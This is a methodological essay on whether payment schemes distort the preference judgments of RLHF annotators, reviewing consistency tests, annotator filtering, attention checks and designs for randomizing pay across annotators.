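In the case of the Christmas request, an annotator who has lied to her own mother to avoid a visit can still sincerely judge that a chatbot shouldn't write such lies for thousands of people. If she refuses to pay $5 to prevent it, she may just have other uses for the money or think the company should pay. People can also hold a machine to a different standard from a friend. For such judgments, the equal splits people choose with imaginary money may be a better guide to what they think is fair than the splits they choose when the money is real and they want to keep it.

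Defenders of real stakes can reply that a choice may have real consequences without affecting the chooser's own pay. In Dickinson (2026), *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, a trolley runs over bags of money that belong to other participants. The person at the lever keeps a $1 bonus whatever happens, so neither income nor self-interest favours either choice. Dickinson tested 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years earlier, and those answers predicted their real choices. This is evidence that hypothetical moral judgments are not just empty talk. But fewer than one in ten participants ever did nothing and let the trolley destroy the larger number of bonuses, so the loss of a dollar may have been too mild to feel like a moral dilemma.

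Facing consequences may also teach people something about their own values. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge unfamiliar situations when they only imagine them. If so, the button-pressers had learned something that the readers had not. But people can later regret a quick choice made under pressure, and then their calmer answer is better evidence of what they think.

### Which judgments real stakes can test

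Real stakes are most useful for checking what people say about their own conduct. If someone says they would give up €100 to save a stranger's life, a researcher can offer them that choice for real and see what they do. Real stakes can also test how people divide small gains and harms among others, provided that the choice doesn't affect their own pay and nobody is watching them.

Real stakes can sometimes test a judgment about a rule. A developer could tell a panel that its majority vote will decide whether a real chatbot writes cover stories, and then keep the promise. If panel members had only two options and received the same fee whichever they chose, the vote would come close to the conditions that Carson and Groves describe. They would be judging how a machine should treat other people, without having to pay for the result. Members who don't care what chatbots do would still have no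 reason to think hard.

Experiments with real stakes cannot test choices about severe harms. Bostyn and colleagues used mice because human victims would have to consent to the shock, and their consent would change the dilemma. Researchers cannot give participants a real choice about helping a stalker or building a weapon, and safety data include many requests of that kind.

The Christmas request is mild enough to test with real stakes. Researchers could let participants choose which of the two replies goes to someone who has asked for an excuse, and see whether their verdicts change when a real mother might receive the message. If more people then chose the honest message, the researchers would know that the consequences had affected the verdict. They would still have to decide whether the survey answers had been careless or the later choices had been an attempt to look good.

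## How can one tell whether pay has distorted a set of judgments?

A developer who buys 10,000 comparisons can count how often annotators chose the honest message over the cover story, but can't tell how many of them meant it. The usual check, training a reward model on most of the comparisons and testing how well it predicts the rest, won't expose a distortion due to pay, because the held-out comparisons come from the same annotators on the same terms. If everyone reported preferring the reply that pays, the reward model would still predict their answers very well.

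Even random errors in preference data barely show up in a reward model's accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected replies in part of a public preference dataset before training reward models on it. Swapping 10% of the records lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16% halved a small model's average score margin between chosen and rejected replies, and swapping 33% did the same for a larger model. Swaps did far more damage on the closest calls, where annotators are probably also most willing to report the answer that pays.

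Asking annotators to explain their choices doesn't help much either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people on Prolific picked the better of two replies and then gave their reasons. Four times per person, the page asking for reasons showed the reply they hadn't picked as their choice. People objected in only 9% of these cases. Some of the others may have noticed but kept quiet, perhaps for fear of having their work rejected. Either way, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the annotator holds the view.

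### From no view to a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to test whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They place answers on a range, with non-attitudes at one end. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Annotation tends to produce non-attitudes because someone with no opinion about two replies usually still has to choose one to get paid.

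Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, are further along the range. They partly reflect a person's values, but a different wording might have produced a different answer. Genuine preferences are at the far end, though some are more settled than others. Ghafouri and colleagues classify mistakes such as misreading the scale separately, as measurement artifacts.

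An employer can test whether an answer reflects a settled view by repeating the item later, rewording it, showing the two replies in the opposite order, or comparing the answer with the annotator's answers to related items. Someone with a settled view should answer consistently across these tests.

### What the tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to PRISM and PluriHarms, whose annotators scored items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM they looked for people who had scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart. They found such gaps in 20% of 683 pairs in the main analysis and 55% of about 44,000 in a wider pool, so the rate depended heavily on which pairs they counted. They then classified by hand the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same.

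| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

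Non-attitudes make up more than half of the cases in the table, but the table covers only inconsistent answers, so that share does not apply to all ratings. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, partly because their method was to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. Three of those were constructed preferences, and the fourth was the only unsettled case in the table.

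PluriHarms compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. It treated three pairs of prompts as equivalent, and 17% of the answers on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. That pair may not have been equivalent, though, since the average ratings were 80 and 65, and only one of the prompts mentioned ignoring alarms. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is more convincing evidence of inconsistency, because the two averages were almost identical but 22% of individuals rated the prompts more than 30 points apart.

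### What happens when a developer drops inconsistent annotators

The headline result is that removing the least consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. Each annotator rated each PluriHarms prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not measure inconsistency with repeats. Instead they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated

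$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of annotator $a$'s ratings within theme $t$. The denominator is the expected variance of a random set of the same annotator's ratings, with as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

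Good judgment can also produce a high ratio. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to cover the whole range from harmless to clearly harmful. They had an AI model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from mild to severe, and chose 150 of the results. An annotator who rates five prompts on one theme at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be distinguishing mild requests from severe ones, but would have a ratio close to 1 if the rest of their ratings were equally spread out. Someone who rates all five at 95 would have a ratio of 0 and look perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent annotators gave harsher ratings, since someone who rates a whole theme near the top of the scale has little room to vary.

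The detailed results also point to smaller effects than the headline figures. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two.

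A filter that reverses one verdict in nine matters, but neither dataset varied how annotators were paid, so the study cannot show whether payment caused any of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a vendor could not avoid the problem by selecting annotators by those traits.

### What each test misses

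Repeating items is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The next table shows how five kinds of annotator would do when choosing between two replies. It assumes that the software randomizes the order of the replies for each new item but keeps the same order when it repeats an item, and that no annotator's view depends on wording or order.

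| Annotator | Same answer when the item is repeated or reworded | Same answer when the replies change places | Answers to related items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a settled view and reports it | 100% | 100% | Fit together |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | No pattern |
| Always clicks the left-hand reply | 100% | 0% | No pattern |
| Is torn, and picks the same side three times in four | 63% | 63% | Weak pattern |
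| Always reports the expected majority view | 100% | 100% | Fit together |

Asking the same question twice can identify annotators who answer at random, but not those who always choose the reply on the left. They are caught only when the replies swap places. Annotators who report the view they expect most people to hold pass both checks. Removing inconsistent annotators can therefore make a bias toward one answer worse. Suppose 60% of annotators are sincere, and 55% of those prefer A, an honest message, to B, a cover story. Another 20% choose at random, and the remaining 20% choose B because they expect it to be popular. A's recorded share is 43%. If the developer removes everyone who chooses at random, A's share falls to 41%, further from the true 55%, even though the data look more reliable.

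The tests also don't reliably distinguish torn annotators from careless ones. With 20 repeated items, luck typically moves a score by 11 percentage points, and a torn annotator who picks A three times in four has an expected score only 13 points above a coin-flipper's. A cutoff that removes most of the coin-flippers will therefore remove many torn annotators too. But these torn annotators do have a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be defensible.

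Filtering out annotators who are torn can reverse the majority. Suppose that 36 of 100 annotators always choose A, 24 always choose B, and 40 are torn and choose A a quarter of the time. A's recorded share is 46% with the torn annotators and 60% without them.

Answers to related items are hard to interpret because people may make finer distinctions than the employer's categories do. An annotator who accepts white lies to relatives but not to employers looks incoherent if the employer counts both as "lying". Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the opposite problem. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the employer meant supportive, will pass every consistency test while answering a different question.

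Consistency becomes an even worse measure if pay depends on it, as it could under the self-consistency checks that Liu and colleagues propose using with bonus contracts. An annotator could then earn the bonus by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the refusal, without weighing the responses.

### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

*Users as Annotators* proposes a check on attention that needs neither repeated nor gold questions, which suits chatbot users, who write their own prompts. The developer generates one reply with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Users who read both should prefer the stronger model's reply more than half the time, while users who click at random will choose it half the time. The method treats each user's choices as a mix of attentive answers and random clicks, as Liu and colleagues do with paid annotators. If attentive users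 prefer the stronger model's reply 74% of the time, a user who picks it 62% of the time is estimated to be attentive for half of their choices.

The evidence comes from simulated users, with a reward model used to simulate the attentive ones. When attentive users preferred the stronger model 74% of the time, filtering out the least attentive users raised the trained chatbot's win rate against its untrained version from 60% to 64%. When both replies came from the same model, filtering did not change the win rate.

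This check makes sense when "stronger" means more accurate or better written. On the Christmas request, both models might write good replies and differ mainly in how readily they refuse. If attentive people split evenly over which model's replies they prefer, the check can't distinguish attentive annotators from careless ones. If 74% of them prefer the stronger model's refusals, an attentive annotator who dislikes refusals will keep choosing the weaker model and look careless. The developer could estimate this share separately for groups with different values, as *Users as Annotators* suggests for users whose prompts differ. But it would need to know what each group prefers, which it was collecting the data to find out.

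### Assigning pay at random

All these checks examine answers collected under one payment scheme. To find out how the scheme affected the answers, an employer has to vary it. The employer can randomly assign annotators to different schemes, give everyone the same comparisons and see whether the answers differ between schemes.

An employer can test whether a bonus for matching colleagues distorts judgments by paying one group a flat fee and another group the same amount on average, with the bonus making up part of it. Keeping average pay equal separates the effect of the bonus from the effect of more money. The employer should assign people to groups only after they have accepted the job, because different offers could attract people with different values. It also has to track who quits, because if the bonus drives away dissenters, the group's answers would change even if nobody changed their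 mind.

The number of people needed in each group, if each person makes one judgment, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares choosing A under the two schemes. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 people per scheme. Detecting a shift to 60% takes about 385, and a shift to 52% takes about 9,800.

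The test needs fewer people if each judges several items, although answers from one person tend to be similar and so add less information than answers from different people. With 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, about 230 people per scheme would be enough to detect the five-point shift. The employer then has to state before the test which reply it expects the bonus to favour on each item. Otherwise a shift towards refusals on one item could cancel out a shift away from them on another.

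An evenly split question can reveal directed error but not carelessness, because random clicking leaves a 50% share at 50%. The experiment therefore also needs some lopsided questions. If 90% of attentive people prefer one reply and a tenth of the annotators start clicking at random, that reply's share falls to 86%. Detecting this drop takes about 1,030 people per scheme.

### Separating conformity from a change of mind

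A difference in answers between the pay schemes would show that pay changed what annotators said, but not whether it changed their views. The employer can investigate this by asking some of the questions again in private, after telling annotators that these answers will not affect their pay or standing.

Suppose half of the flat-fee group choose the honest message both when their answers count and in private. If 40% of the bonus group choose it when the answers count and 50% do in private, some of them reported a view they did not hold. If 40% choose it both times, the bonus scheme probably changed what people thought, perhaps by making them read more closely or think about other people's opinions.

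Private answers are reliable only if annotators trust that they will stay private. Annotators who have had work rejected without explanation may not believe their vendor, so it would be better for outside researchers to ask the questions, preferably on another day. People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or because they have come to believe it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who were misled about their own choices later shifted their preferences to match what they had been told they chose. So the payment scheme may still have distorted people's judgment even if their private answers match their paid ones.

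The private round should include a "no opinion" option. If 30% choose it, a good part of the paid data came from people who had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and advise against penalising people who use it. The researchers could ask everyone the same follow-up question, whatever they answered, so that choosing "no opinion" doesn't become the quickest way to finish.

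The employer could then train a reward model on each group's answers and see whether the models score new replies differently. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment that varied screen layout instead of pay. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people on Prolific, all paid a fixed hourly wage, to five layouts of the same two questions, about whether a tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%, and models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. An employer could keep this design and replace the five layouts with payment schemes.

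### The closest existing experiments

No published study appears to have randomly assigned annotators to payment schemes and compared the RLHF preference data they produced, though several studies come close in some respects.

Liu and colleagues tested their golden questions on preference data with 90 annotators, but they varied the type of question and kept the bonus the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) varied how people were trained and what they were asked, but kept pay at about $15 an hour. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) varied pay among its 307 annotators. Some earned a flat £4.50 and others could earn £3 more for accuracy, which improved accuracy by 3%. However, they were labelling images, a task with right and wrong answers, and not stating preferences.

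The closest experiment on subjective labels is in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu, 2016). The researchers asked 1,135 people on Mechanical Turk to name the main emotion in each of ten tweets. Everyone earned 50 cents and could earn a 10-cent bonus, but the researchers randomly varied what they said the bonus was for. The stated reasons included extra effort, the approval of experts or professors, and agreement with other workers. One version, based on the peer truth serum, promised the bonus for answers that "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel".

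The wording of the bonus made no difference on easy tweets. On sarcastic or confusing ones, people who read the peer truth serum version agreed with other workers more than any other group did, and people asked only for extra effort agreed least. So a single sentence about a 10-cent bonus changed how people labelled ambiguous text. Madjiheurem and colleagues interpret the extra agreement as better work. But they defined a correct label as one that was popular across all the groups, so we can't tell from their results whether people read the tweets more carefully or guessed what others would say. The study also had no group without a bonus and didn't have people repeat the task privately.

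A vendor could run a longer test within a real project, where annotators could lose their jobs. It could introduce its next change in pay or time limits for a randomly chosen half of its annotators a month before the rest, and compare the two halves' answers from that month. This would require adding only a few private questions.
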